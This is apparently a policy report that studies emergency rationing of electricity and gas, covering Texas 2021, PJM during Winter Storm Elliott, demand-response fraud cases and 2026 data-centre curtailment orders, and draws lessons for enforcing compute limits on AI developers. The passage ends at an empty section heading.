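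A pro rata rule is quick because the operator needs only one percentage for each utility and doesn't have to judge whose electricity matters most. ERCOT sets the percentages in advance from the previous year's peak loads, so a utility can't reduce its share of the cuts by changing its use on the day. The disadvantage is that a utility whose customers have already saved power, or lost it to fallen lines, still has to cut the same number of megawatts.

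Each utility then exempts circuits that serve critical customers. In Texas, critical customers include hospitals, police and fire stations, water plants, military sites and people who depend on medical equipment at home. Because a utility usually switches whole circuits, a house that shares one with a hospital keeps its power too. The exemptions don't reduce the size of the cut, so the remaining customers bear more of it.

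Britain has a similar rule for long shortages. The UK government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code* aims to share electricity as equally as is reasonably practicable, while sites on a list drawn up beforehand stay connected for as long as possible. The code does not apply to sudden failures, which leave no time to publish a rota of outages.

### Texas in February 2021

An Arctic front reached Texas in mid-February 2021, and electricity demand hit a winter record of 69,871 MW on the evening of Sunday the 14th. Power stations then began to freeze or run short of gas. Most American grids can import large amounts of power from their neighbours, but ERCOT could import only just over 1,000 MW. The table shows what ERCOT's operators did in the early hours of Monday, using figures from FERC and NERC.

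| Time (a.m.) | Operators' action | Firm cuts ordered so far | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | EEA 1; paid demand response | None | 59.958 Hz |
| 1:07 | EEA 2; more contracted cuts | None | 59.868 Hz |
| 1:20 | EEA 3; first firm cut | 1,000 MW | 59.944 Hz |
| 1:45 | Second cut | 2,000 MW | 59.820 Hz |
| 1:50 | Third cut | 5,000 MW | 59.496 Hz |
| 1:55 | Fourth cut | 8,500 MW | 59.306 Hz |
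| 2:00 | Fifth cut | 10,500 MW | Above 60 Hz by 2:02 |

The first firm cuts were too small. Between 1:35 and 1:49 a.m. the grid lost more than 3,200 MW of generation, but the operators ordered only another 1,000 MW of cuts. At 1:51 the frequency fell below 59.4 Hz. Texas rules let generators disconnect automatically after nine minutes at or below that level. If the frequency had stayed there that long, about 17,000 MW of generation would have disconnected, which could have blacked out the whole ERCOT grid. The frequency recovered after four minutes and 23 seconds.

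The automatic relays helped little. The first block of ordinary circuits was due to disconnect at 59.3 Hz, but the frequency fell only to 59.304 Hz, and only about 276 MW tripped. The frequency could have stayed between the two thresholds until the generators disconnected, with most of the relays never acting. The grid survived because control-room operators ordered much larger cuts in time.

Contracted reductions were also small compared with the need. That night ERCOT called on about 900 MW of paid emergency response and got another 423 MW from other contracted customers, roughly 1,300 MW in total. By 7 p.m. on Monday, firm cuts had reached 20,000 MW. Calling on some of these customers early also reduced the reserve, because once they had disconnected, their relays could no longer help in a sudden drop in frequency. Customers' contribution to the reserve fell from 907 MW to 391 MW in five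 minutes.

The firm cuts lasted 70.5 hours, according to *2021 Cold Weather*, Coleman's presentation for NERC. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died during the cold spell, most from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

### Why the outages didn't rotate

During load shedding, a utility is supposed to rotate the outages. It disconnects one group of circuits for perhaps an hour, then restores it and disconnects another, so that nobody goes without heat for long. But the utility can restore one group only if it has another it can cut, and utilities in Texas had too few circuits they could cut.

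At least 25% of the load had to stay connected so that the automatic relays would have something to disconnect. The operator also couldn't cut critical circuits. If the operator needs to cut a fraction *c* of the load, the relays reserve a fraction *u*, and critical circuits use a further fraction *k*, then the share of the remaining load that must be off at any moment is *c*/(1 − *u* − *k*). FERC and NERC put the Texas cuts at 14–28% of peak load. With *u* at 25% and *k* at 30%, which is an assumption for this example, a 14% cut would keep 31% of the unprotected load off at any time, and a 28% cut would keep 62% off. With the 28% cut, an ordinary home would lose power for about 15 hours a day even if the outages rotated perfectly.

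The utilities had planned for much smaller cuts. Many struggled to rotate the outages at all, and some used circuits reserved for the relays, leaving less automatic protection if the frequency plunged again. As a result, a household on a protected circuit might never lose power, while another a few streets away could be without it for days.

The list of critical customers also left out most of the gas production and processing sites that the inquiry surveyed, partly because a site had to ask its utility for protection. When utilities cut power to these sites, gas production fell, and so did the fuel supply to power stations. Loss of power caused between a fifth and a quarter of the fall in gas production over the whole event, but this share includes power outages caused by the weather, which the inquiry could not separate from the ordered cuts. About 60% of the gas-fired units that had trouble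 with fuel supply were already in difficulty before ERCOT ordered any cuts, so the cuts did not start the problem.

FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards EOP-011-4 and TOP-002-5* (2024) responded to this failure with requirements to protect critical gas sites. A compute limit could fail in the same way if it lasts until a company completes a safety test but stops the company from using the chips it needs to run that test. Exemptions to such a limit have to include that work.

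### Gas operators begin with a charge

Large gas customers often buy gas from one company and pay another to carry it. The customer or its agent has to arrange for as much gas to enter the pipeline as the customer burns. If less enters, the pipeline company has to make up the difference from linepack or storage.

According to California's utility regulator, the CPUC (2016), Southern California Gas Company (SoCalGas) used to require customers to balance their gas supply and use only over a month, to within 10%, because it had plenty of storage to cover daily differences. After a major leak severely limited use of its Aliso Canyon storage field, SoCalGas had less gas in reserve to cover imbalances, so it asked for a temporary rule requiring customers to balance to within 5% every day.

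SoCalGas issues an operational flow order when it forecasts that balancing will take too much gas out of storage, according to its *CI Winter Preparation Guide*. The order requires customers or their agents to match supply and use within a set tolerance for that day. The control room decides in its "sole judgment" whether to issue one, so customers can't delay an order by disputing the forecast. The table shows the year-round scale from SoCalGas' *Revisions to Rule No. 30* (2023). A therm is a unit of energy equal to about 29 kilowatt-hours.

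| Stage | Daily tolerance | Charge per therm outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | $0.025 |
| 2 | 20% | $0.10 |
| 3 | 15% | $0.50 |
| 3.1 | 15% | $1.00 |
| 3.2 | 15% | $1.50 |
| 3.3 | 15% | $2.00 |
| 4 | 5% | $2.50 |
| 5 | 5% | $2.50 plus a daily balancing rate |
| Emergency flow order | None | $5.00 plus a daily balancing rate |

Suppose a factory burns 100,000 therms in a day but brings in only 80,000, a shortfall of 20%. At stages 1 and 2, it pays nothing. At stage 3, its shortfall exceeds the tolerance by 5,000 therms, and it pays $2,500. At stage 4, the excess is 15,000 therms, and it pays $37,500. Under an emergency flow order, it pays $100,000 plus the balancing rate for the whole shortfall.

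The factory can avoid the charge by burning less gas or by finding more. An operational flow order therefore doesn't ration use directly, and a customer who can pay for extra supply may carry on as normal. The company compares two meter readings and adds the charge to the bill, without having to prove that anyone meant to break the rule. But the charge limits a customer only if it exceeds what the customer gains by ignoring the order, and some customers will find $5 a therm cheaper than stopping a production line.

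An earlier winter version of the scale raised the charge from $5 to $25 per ten therms in a single step, equivalent to the move from $0.50 to $2.50 in the table. According to the CPUC's *Assigned Commissioner's Ruling Directing Southern California Gas Company to Extend Rule 30* (2021), a 2019 decision adopted the eight-stage scale so that charges would rise more gradually.

### Interruptible gas and backup fuel

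Pipeline companies also sell firm and interruptible service. A firm customer pays to reserve space in the pipe and pays again to use it. An interruptible customer pays only for use and gets whatever space is left. When customers request more than the pipeline can carry, SoCalGas fills firm requests first, in three ranks, and interruptible requests last. If it can't meet all the requests in a rank, it reduces them pro rata.

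Interruptible gas service suits a customer who can switch to another fuel. A factory or hospital with an oil tank can save money all year and burn oil on the few days when the gas stops. The service works badly for a customer who has no good alternative and is betting that the gas won't be interrupted.

Many power stations in the south-central United States seem to have bet that suppliers would not cut off their gas. FERC and NERC found that only 29% of the gas-fired units that had outages because of fuel supply problems during the February 2021 freeze had firm contracts for both the gas and its transport. Firm contracts did not guarantee that a unit would keep running, since producers had little gas to deliver. But grid planners had counted on the full output of plants whose contracts let suppliers cut off their fuel in severe cold.

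AI companies could take the same risk with interruptible compute. A buyer might accept a discount in exchange for stopping on request, then get the request in the last week of an important training run.

### Who loses gas first

If charges and interruptible contracts don't save enough gas, the gas company moves to curtailment, a temporary, ordered reduction in customers' use. California divides customers into core, mainly homes and small businesses, and noncore, such as power stations, refineries and large factories. The company curtails noncore customers first.

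The priority affects how much pipeline and storage capacity SoCalGas has to maintain. *Proposed Decision on Track 1A and 1B Issues* (Bemesderfer, 2022), a draft ruling by a CPUC judge, explains that SoCalGas must plan to serve everyone on the coldest day expected in ten years, but only core customers on the coldest day expected in 35. In 2020, SoCalGas expected total demand of 4,983 million cubic feet on the ten-year day and core demand of 3,460 million on the 35-year day. Its capacity was 4,130 million, enough to meet the 35-year standard but not the ten-year one.

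The shortfall on the ten-year day would have been 853 million cubic feet, or 17% of total demand. Under a pro rata rule, every customer would lose 17%. Under the priority rule, homes would lose nothing and noncore customers would lose up to 56% of their gas. (Core demand would be no higher than on the 35-year day, so noncore demand would be at least 1,523 million cubic feet.)

People disagree most about the order of cuts within the noncore group. According to the CPUC, in 2015 SoCalGas and its sister company in San Diego proposed a seven-step queue whose first steps would cut gas to power stations that can vary their output. Cutting their gas early helps the gas network because a few phone calls can save a great deal of gas, and the electricity grid may be able to get power elsewhere. But it can also pass the shortage on to electricity customers. The large electricity company Southern California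 Edison and a group representing gas-fired generators objected, and the parties eventually negotiated a settlement.

With a priority list, the operator has to decide well before the emergency whose use matters most. The pro rata rule avoids most of the argument over priority, but it would have cut homes and refineries by the same percentage.

### Britain's gas emergency stages

Britain relies more openly on orders. Corona Energy's *What is a Network Gas Supply Emergency?* describes four stages, preceded by a warning that supply and demand may not balance. In the first stage, operators prepare for a possible emergency and use measures such as extra linepack. In the second, once an independent coordinator has declared the emergency, the networks can order large customers to stop using gas. The third is allocating the remaining gas and isolating parts of the network, and the fourth is restoration.

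National Gas, which runs the national pipelines, says the orders start with the largest industrial consumers. A site that receives one must stop using gas, rather than reduce its use by a percentage. SGN, a regional gas network, tells large users in *Gas supply emergencies* that the law requires them to stop as soon as their network contacts them. Another network, Cadent, gives the order by phone or in person. It also makes practice calls and keeps a list of emergency contacts for each site.

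Hospitals and similar sites can apply for priority status, but this doesn't guarantee their gas supply. According to npower Business Solutions' *Energy supply emergencies*, the networks contact other sites before priority sites, which may keep using gas for essential purposes. Priority sites must stop if a network directs them to, and the network won't keep supplying them if homes would lose gas as a result.

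Some smaller businesses are protected because they share pipes with homes, which makes them hard to disconnect safely. The safety regulator, HSE, describes a minimum stock of gas that operators store for these businesses, homes and priority sites. Large sites are disconnected first, partly because a network can save a lot of gas with a few calls and partly because they are easy to isolate.

### The EU's 15% cut

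In 2022 Russia cut pipeline gas deliveries to much of Europe, causing a shortage that lasted months. In August the EU's governments agreed to try to use 15% less gas through March 2023 than their average for the same months of the previous five years. Each country chose its own methods. The target was voluntary, and although the governments could vote to make it binding if the shortage became severe, they never did. A binding target would have come with exemptions for countries such as Ireland and Malta whose gas networks had no direct connection to another EU country's.

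Gas use fell by 17.7% over the period, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. Finland's fell by more than half, while some countries fell short of a 15% cut.

The voluntary target was only partly responsible for the drop in gas use. Wholesale gas prices in August 2022 were more than ten times their usual level before the crisis, and much of the winter was mild. Factories closed or switched fuels because gas had become too expensive, and many would have done so without a target. The effect of high prices would be hard to repeat with compute, because an order to stop training doesn't make training more expensive for the companies that ignore it.

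The baseline would also need to change. A five-year average works for gas because demand is fairly stable. If a company's compute had doubled every year, its average over the previous five years would be about 19% of its current use. A target 15% below that average would require it to cut its current use by about 84%.

### What makes these systems work

The most basic requirement is a meter at every customer. SoCalGas can charge for a shortfall of 20,000 therms because it knows how much gas went in and how much the customer burned. On a power grid, the operator can also see the total change almost immediately. By 2:15 a.m. on February 15, ERCOT had ordered 10,500 MW of firm cuts, and its load had fallen by 10,745 MW. Cloud companies already meter chip-hours to bill their customers, but a company that owns its chips may have no outside meter.

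A published tariff or standing contract also sets the notice, tolerance and charge for a cut in advance, so the operator doesn't have to negotiate during an emergency. The order of priority is set in advance too, though an incomplete list caused serious harm in Texas.

Operators also rehearse load shedding. MISO runs monthly drills with its local operators, in which they practise the instructions and test their communications without disconnecting anyone. SPP holds a voluntary annual drill, and FERC and NERC found that only one utility had ever missed it, because of a real emergency. ERCOT cancelled its winter 2020 drills because of the pandemic, just before the largest controlled power cut in American history. Better practice might have helped the utilities rotate the outages, but it couldn't have given them more circuits to cut.

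Electricity has the further advantage that a utility can open a circuit and cut off the customers on it without their agreement. Britain's gas networks first have to phone a factory and rely on its staff to turn off the supply. A compute limit addressed to buyers would work in much the same way, except that a gas network can send someone to check the meter.

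## Do customers cut their use when they are told to?

Customers who have agreed to cut their use mostly keep to their contracts, but even then the operator may get much less relief than it planned for. This is possible because there is more than one way to measure a cut. The choice of measure also affects how easily a customer can cheat.

### Baselines and firm service levels

A meter records only the electricity a customer actually used, so the operator has to estimate how much the customer would have used without the order. This estimate, called the baseline, is usually an average of the customer's use on recent similar days. If the baseline is *B* and metered use during the event is *M*, the operator credits the customer with a cut of *B* − *M*.

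A customer can inflate the baseline by using more power on the days that set it. Suppose a site that normally draws 80 MW raises its use to 100 MW on those days, then returns to 80 MW during the event. The operator credits it with a 20 MW cut that never happened. If the site also cuts its normal use by 10 MW, it gets credit for 30 MW.

Inflating a baseline costs more when it averages more days. With a ten-day baseline, a site that inflates its use on only one day raises the average to just 82 MW. To raise the average by the full 20 MW, the site has to waste electricity on all ten days, and it may not know which ten will count. A baseline taken from the few hours before an event is much cheaper to inflate.

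A firm service level requires no estimate of what the customer would otherwise have used. The contract sets a fixed number, say 60 MW, and the customer has to stay at or below it during an event. The customer gains nothing by running at 100 MW the week before. But a site already drawing 55 MW, perhaps because of a holiday, complies without reducing its use.

A compute limit can set a firm service level, such as a maximum of 50,000 running chips, or require a cut from a baseline, such as halving last month's use. A buyer who expected a baseline order could raise its baseline beforehand by running pointless work on idle chips.

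### Winter Storm Elliott

PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. During Winter Storm Elliott, about 47,000 MW of generation was unavailable by the morning of December 24, 2022. PJM called on customers who had sold it demand response, a commitment to cut their use when told to. These customers generally take part through aggregators, companies that sign them up, pass on PJM's instructions and share the payment with them.

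The customers had 30, 60 or 120 minutes to respond, depending on their contracts. On Friday the 23rd PJM told the 30- and 60-minute groups to cut their use in the early evening, and at 4:20 the next morning it called on all three groups. The table combines figures from PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) and O'Neill's *Load Management and PRD Performance* (2023), a presentation to PJM's members.

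| | December 23 | December 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut PJM expected | 4,336 MW | About 7,400 MW |
| Actual cut, estimated from meter data | About 1,100 MW | About 2,400 MW |
| Actual cut as a share of expected | 25% | 32% |
| Performance against firm service levels | About 119% of commitment | About 129% of commitment |

The customers did more than their contracts required, but PJM got a quarter to a third of the relief it was counting on. PJM measures compliance by subtracting a customer's actual use from its seasonal peak. On December 24, customers had committed to 7,522 MW and were credited with 129% of that, or about 9,700 MW, but they actually cut their use by about 2,400 MW. The other 7,300 MW or so was electricity they would not have been using at that time anyway. The date probably explains a lot of this, since many factories and offices would have been closed or winding down for Christmas.

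PJM requires aggregators to estimate how much load customers will actually cut, because customers may already be using less than usual. These estimates were three to four times the actual cuts. PJM could only work this out later, from customers' meter data. So on Saturday morning, about ten hours after Friday's call had produced a quarter of the full amount, its operators again planned on almost all of it.

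Demand response does not always fall this far short. After a storm in Ohio earlier in 2022, it delivered 86% of what PJM expected, according to RTO Insider's *PJM Operating Committee Briefs* (2022).

Two smaller groups did badly during Elliott even on the contractual measure. The first was customers who had agreed to drop to a firm service level as soon as the price of electricity passed a set point during an emergency. O'Neill puts their performance at about 42% of commitment on the first day and 54% on the second. The other group was 339 small generators that local utilities can run to draw less power from the grid. PJM expected 1,316 MW from them and got less than half of that on each day. It had never before checked how these generators performed in an emergency.

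### What failure cost during Elliott

PJM charges a supplier for each five-minute interval in which it falls short of its commitment. At the general rate of $250.69 per MW, failing for an hour cost about $3,000 per MW, and failing for all 23 hours of the emergency cost about $69,000 per MW.

Few demand response customers had to pay much. Most had met their firm service levels, and PJM lets an aggregator use one customer's extra reduction to cover another's shortfall. In the hour from 7 a.m. on December 24, this netting reduced the average shortfall from 528 MW to 126 MW (both figures include the customers who respond to prices). Netting makes sense for a grid because only the total reduction matters. Under a compute limit, it could defeat the purpose, because a cloud provider could offset one buyer's forbidden training run against another buyer's idle chips.

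Power stations accounted for nearly all of the failures. PJM initially calculated charges of about $1.80 billion for roughly 750 power stations and other suppliers that failed in the emergency. The same suppliers were due $2.17 billion that year for promising to be available, so on average they would have kept about a sixth of that money.

PJM also caps the charge for any one year at the equivalent of 45 hours of complete failure, which was more than enough to cover Elliott. If a 14-day (336-hour) compute limit had a similar cap, a buyer who ignored it completely would reach the maximum charge before the end of the second day and could keep ignoring it for the other twelve days at no extra cost.

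### The lights at Camden Yards

The best-known case of an inflated baseline involves Camden Yards, a baseball park in Baltimore. Enerwise, an aggregator, had enrolled the Maryland Stadium Authority, whose facilities include the park and the football stadium next door. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes the case.

Enerwise promised PJM a cut of 4.6 MW for the summer of 2009. An ice store that could take over from the electric chillers would provide 1 MW, and two diesel generators would provide 1.8 MW each. But the generators were liable to shut down if they ran together. Enerwise knew this and still registered the full amount before anyone had ordered the parts to repair them.

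PJM had just introduced a one-hour test for customers it had not called on by mid-August. Any shortfall now carried a penalty of 120% of the revenue, whereas previously there had been no penalty. Enerwise could choose when to run its test, and picked 2 p.m. on August 18. That morning its engineer bypassed a sensor so that both generators could run, and restored it after the test. Nobody at the stadium knew how to bypass the sensor, so the second generator would have been unreliable in a real emergency.

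The stadium's staff also testified that Enerwise had told them to "turn on everything" they could before an event. They ran the stadium lights, air handlers and other equipment in the hours before the test and powered them down 15 minutes before it began. Enerwise used a same-day baseline, which compares use during the event with use in the hours around it, so the extra load counted as part of the cut.

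The staff did the same before three real emergencies in 2010. On September 24, PJM announced an emergency that would start two hours later. Just afterward, people in Baltimore noticed the stadium lights come on, although the Orioles weren't playing. They told PJM, which refused to let Enerwise use the same-day baseline. Measured by a different method, the stadium had met its commitment in all three emergencies without relying on the lights.

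Enerwise accepted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules. It paid a penalty of $780,000 and gave up $20,726 in profit. It also agreed to spend $500,000 on real-time meters and on equipment that could switch off customers' load remotely.

### A baseline that never expires

Two cases from New England show how a customer could keep an inflated baseline for much longer. Paper mills often generate some of their own electricity. If a mill runs its generator less, it draws more from the grid even though it uses no more power.

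FERC's enforcement staff alleged that the Rumford paper mill, urged by its adviser, Competitive Energy Services, ran its own generator below normal while the grid operator was setting the mill's baseline. When the generator returned to normal, the mill seemed to have cut its demand. Lincoln Paper and Tissue, which also had its own generation, offered to reduce its load every day at the minimum price, and the operator almost always accepted. FERC explains that the programme's rules left the old baseline in place when offers were accepted, so Lincoln could collect daily payments for running its plant as usual. FERC later ordered penalties and repayment, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *FERC Orders Civil Penalties and Disgorgement for Manipulation of ISO New England*.

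The New England programme left days with a real cut out of the baseline because counting them would have lowered the baselines of customers who responded often, giving them less credit for the same effort. A compute limit that the government renewed several times would have the same problem if the baseline were updated each time, because the limit would tighten most for the buyers who had obeyed. Measuring every cut against the weeks before the first order would avoid this, but it would keep rewarding buyers who had inflated their use in those weeks.

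### Customers who never knew they had enrolled

Some aggregators have sold cuts from customers who had never heard of the aggregator. Philip Mango set up Ketchup Caddy to sell a car accessory, then turned it into a demand response business in 2018. A friend wrote a program to collect customers' data from the website of Ameren Illinois, an electricity company. According to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalties* (2024), Mango then enrolled these customers with MISO without contacting any of them.

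Ketchup Caddy sold MISO 211 MW of cuts in 2019, 303 MW in 2020 and 372 MW in 2021. MISO's rules at first accepted a "mock test" as proof that a customer could respond. The company sent graphs of hours when a customer's use happened to drop, and Mango admitted he knew that none of the customers would respond to a real call. MISO rejected some of the customers, but only because another company had already enrolled them. It paid Ketchup Caddy every week until October 2021, when it learned of the fraud and removed the company from the market. FERC's investigation began with an anonymous tip.

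The false capacity also lowered the auction price for everyone else. FERC's staff estimated that this cost other suppliers $17.6 million. FERC fined the company $25 million and Mango $1.5 million, and ordered Mango to repay $506,502. His partner had already given up $525,452 in a settlement. Neither Mango nor the company answered FERC's order to explain themselves, and a business this small seems unlikely to be able to pay $25 million.

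Voltus, an established aggregator, settled a similar investigation a month later. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2025) describes an inquiry into whether the company had registered customers without their knowledge between 2016 and 2020 and sold MISO cuts in electricity use that those customers would not have made. Voltus neither admitted nor denied the violations.

A compute provider could do something similar by offering to pause training runs that nobody had planned. Checking with the buyers would expose the simplest version of this, but not if the buyer and the provider were the same company.

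### Gas customers with a second fuel

The evidence on gas customers is thinner. New York utilities' rules for interruptible gas focus on making sure that customers can switch to another fuel. NYSEG's *Service Classification No. 3 Interruptible Sales Service* (2020) requires each customer to keep enough alternative fuel and equipment to operate continuously while the gas is off. National Grid's (2023) procedures, which took effect in November, provide for checking customers' backup fuel and inspecting the sites of those who did not cut their interruptible gas use to zero when asked.

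Con Edison, which supplies gas in New York City, lets a customer burn two therms an hour for ignition during an interruption. It bills everything above that at nine times the normal interruptible rate or at twice the cost of the gas plus delivery, whichever is higher. According to Con Edison's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a customer who reports broken equipment still pays these charges, and the failure still counts as a violation. This rule is much stricter than the AI Kill Switch Act's 30-day allowance for technical defects.

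Rules like these suggest that some customers fail to switch, but they don't show how many. Accounts of voluntary cuts are also weak evidence. During the December 2022 freeze, National Grid asked all its gas customers in Brooklyn, Queens, Staten Island and Long Island to use less. It later thanked them and said that every thermostat had helped, which may be true but is an anecdote from the company that made the appeal.

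Power stations provide better data on whether a second fuel works. PJM found that during Winter Storm Elliott, gas plants able to burn another fuel lost an average of 5.6% of their capacity to fuel problems, compared with 13.8% for gas-only plants with firm supply arrangements and 33.9% for those without. These figures cover only one storm, and owners who pay for a second fuel may also maintain their plants better. But the gap is large and supports New York's insistence on working backup equipment.

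### Remote control, tests and meters

Cuts are most dependable when the customer doesn't have to act. In Texas in February 2021, utilities opened the circuits themselves, and load fell by slightly more than the operator had ordered. In PJM, demand response customers had to switch off their own equipment, and some had little to switch off. The comparison isn't perfect, because the Texas figure measures a change in the whole grid's load, while PJM had to estimate what each customer would have used. But the gap between about 100% in Texas and 25–32% in PJM is too large for measurement alone to explain. The remote control equipment in the Enerwise settlement would give an aggregator some of the control that a utility has over its circuits.

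Testing helps only if the test resembles an emergency. In the year of Winter Storm Elliott, customers that PJM had not called on in a real event had to take a test. They achieved 410% of their commitments, compared with 125% for customers in real events, according to PJM (2023). The tested group made up only about 5.5% of the total commitment, so it may have been unusual. Even so, its test result is weak evidence of how customers would respond to a real call at 4:20 a.m. on Christmas Eve. Cadent's practice calls to large gas users in Britain have a similar limitation, because an answered phone shows that the network can reach the site, but not that the staff would turn off the gas.

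MISO has since made its tests harder to avoid. According to the Troutman Energy Report, in November 2025 FERC approved stricter conditions for customers who want to skip a test that requires a real reduction, and stricter tests for those with a firm service level. This would make a scheme like Ketchup Caddy's more difficult, because a customer who doesn't know about the test won't cut its use.

Meters are most useful when the operator can read them during the event. PJM got detailed data on Elliott too late to correct its plan for the second morning. It does require customers to be measured individually where possible. Enerwise (now CPower) wanted to estimate the response of some homes from a statistical sample, even though the homes had meters that record use at short intervals. PJM's rules did not allow this, and FERC's *Order Denying Complaint* (2024) rejected the company's challenge to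 them. Sampling can give a good estimate for thousands of similar homes, but it would be useless for a handful of AI companies, because one large buyer's refusal to cut could cancel out the cuts of several others.

### Fines and the chance of getting caught

The table shows that FERC's penalties are usually much larger than the gain. It includes a settlement with OhmConnect, a Californian provider that FERC investigated over bids it might not have been able to fulfil. The Voltus figures come from its FERC settlement, and the amounts for the New England cases are those that FERC's staff recommended.

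| Company | Gain to repay | Penalty | Penalty as a multiple of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive Energy Services | $166,841 | $7.5 million | 45 |
| Enerwise | $20,726 | $780,000 | 38 |
| Ketchup Caddy and its two owners | $1.03 million | $26.5 million | 26 |
| OhmConnect | $8,906 | $141,094 | 16 |
| Lincoln Paper and Tissue | $379,016 | $4.4 million | 12 |
| Voltus | $7.08 million | $10.9 million | 1.5 |

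The company with the largest gain faced the smallest penalty relative to its gain. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, and they are not fully comparable because Voltus settled while Ketchup Caddy never responded. But a penalty of 38 times the profit is easy to impose when the profit is $20,726. The same multiple would have meant a $269 million penalty for Voltus. An AI company could gain far more from ignoring a compute limit than any company in the table gained, so regulators might find it hard to keep penalties at a high multiple of the gain.

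A large fine also deters less if offenders rarely get caught, and luck played a big part in both of the cases with the fullest records. Enerwise's scheme was discovered because people in Baltimore could see a lit stadium with no game on, but passers-by can't see what the chips in a data centre are working on. Ketchup Caddy's was discovered because somebody sent in a tip, after MISO had been paying for more than two years for cuts that never happened. The penalties were also slow. FERC approved the Enerwise settlement almost four years after the stadium test, and fined Ketchup Caddy more than five years after it sold its first cuts.

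## Can a grid operator already cut power to AI data centres?

Texas utilities can disconnect large new data centres during a power shortage, and in 2026 the federal government repeatedly let grid operators order data centres onto their own backup generators. PJM, a grid operator, wanted a standing rule that would cut power to some new data centres before other customers, but the federal energy regulator, FERC, rejected it in October. These powers exist to prevent blackouts and would be a poor way to limit AI computing, mainly because a data centre can keep its chips running after it loses grid supply.

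### Texas Senate Bill 6

During the February 2021 freeze, many Texas households lost power while industrial sites kept running. Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, makes it easier to cut power to large customers in a similar shortage.

The law's main threshold is 75 MW, enough to run roughly 54,000 Nvidia H100s, assuming each needs about 1.4 kW, including its share of the servers and cooling. According to Utility Dive, sites of this size that connect to the Texas grid from January 2026 must install shutoff equipment, and their utility can disconnect them during load shedding. The requirement doesn't apply to critical customers or to data centres that connected earlier.

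The law also creates a voluntary programme in which large customers compete to sell reductions in their power use at certain times of year. They get at least 24 hours' notice and can either reduce their computing or switch to backup generators. Customers who already cut their use when wholesale prices rise, or who take part in another reliability programme, can't join, which should reduce the risk of paying for cuts that would have happened anyway.

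When the law passed, it was unclear how many data centres would volunteer. Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG, which welcomed the law, said some operators seemed willing and others resisted. The consultancy Aurora Energy Research estimated that up to half of the 35,000 MW of data centres it expected in Texas by 2030 could give some help in an emergency.

The Public Utility Commission of Texas has since written stricter rules for large data centres that share a grid connection with an existing power station, an arrangement called co-location. Under these rules, described in White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026), the data centre must be able to stop drawing power within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction from ERCOT. It gets no payment for this, can't join any paid demand response programme, and can't avoid the cut by arranging for extra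 power from a generator elsewhere.

### Two data centres behind one wind farm

The commission first tested these powers on July 24, 2026, in a case about a 265.5 MW wind farm in the Texas Panhandle. A 265 MW data centre at the site, Crusoe Load One, was already required to shut down in an emergency. Its developer, Crusoe, wanted to add a 260 MW AI data centre in partnership with Google. ERCOT recommended requiring both to shut down in an emergency, a total cut of 525.5 MW, or about twice the wind farm's capacity.

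The companies called this double-counting. They argued that the law let the commission make up for the power the grid lost when the wind farm began serving a data centre, and that Load One's obligation already covered all of it. ERCOT replied that a cap based on the generator's size would let a developer pair a huge data centre with a tiny generator and protect most of the data centre's load from cuts.

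The commission agreed with ERCOT, and an example shows why. Suppose the wind farm is producing 100 MW and both data centres are running at full load, using all the wind power and another 425 MW from the grid. If only Load One stops, the other data centre still uses all the wind power and takes 160 MW from the grid, so the grid gains 265 MW. If both stop, the grid saves 425 MW and receives the 100 MW of wind power, a gain of 525 MW.

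Crusoe also argued that a 30-minute shutdown could damage servers and lose data. The commission treated this as a commercial risk the company had accepted in return for a faster connection, but agreed that ERCOT should give 60 minutes' notice "when practicable".

During the case, Crusoe transferred the project to a separate company, Ensign Infrastructure, to keep the liabilities off its own balance sheet. The commission attached the order's conditions to the physical site, so they also bind any later owner. This approach is useful for compute limits because an order addressed to a named AI developer could miss a data centre owned by a financing company, but a condition on the site would still apply.

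### Federal orders to use backup power

Outside Texas, the US Secretary of Energy has the strongest emergency authority. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary order temporary changes to the generation, delivery or transmission of electricity during a shortage or a sudden rise in demand. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* describes this as broad discretion to require almost any temporary change to how the electricity system operates.

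In January 2026, as Winter Storm Fern approached, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked grid operators to prepare to use backup generators at data centres and other large sites. The Department of Energy then began issuing orders authorising operators to use them. The table gives the main orders outside Florida, with dates from the department's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c): ERCOT 202-26-01* (2026), its order to Duke Energy, and its pages on the PJM orders of January, May, June, July and September.

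| Operator | In effect in 2026, including extensions |
|---|---|
| ERCOT | January 24–27 |
| Duke Energy (the Carolinas) | January 26–30 |
| PJM | January 26 – February 2 |
| PJM | May 18–20 |
| PJM | June 30 – July 7 |
| PJM | July 14–21 |
| PJM | September 1–8 |
| PJM | October 13–16 |

The May order, the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026), is typical. It allowed PJM to direct data centres and other large customers to run their backup generators as a last resort, just before or during the highest level of grid emergency, when operators cut power to firm customers. The order exempted generators that serve hospitals, emergency call centres, water plants, military sites and similar facilities. PJM had to tell the department within a day if it used this authority.

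In its application for the June order, PJM (2026) asked the department to make clear that utilities could enforce such orders by disconnecting large customers from the grid to move them onto backup power.

The October order came during unusually warm autumn weather, which raised demand while many power stations were closed for maintenance. PJM expected demand of about 111,500 MW on October 13, well below its summer peak, but had 61,591 MW of generation out of service. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026) announced the order the day after PJM applied. It also said the country had more than 35,000 MW of unused backup generation.

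The Department of Energy can work even faster than that. Its *Energy Department Prevented Blackouts & Saved American Lives During Winter Storms* (2026) reports that it issued fifteen emergency orders and five extensions in one week, taking just under five hours on average for each. Many of these concerned power stations rather than data centres, but the department could issue orders for several regions within a day.

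### Did an operator call on any data centre?

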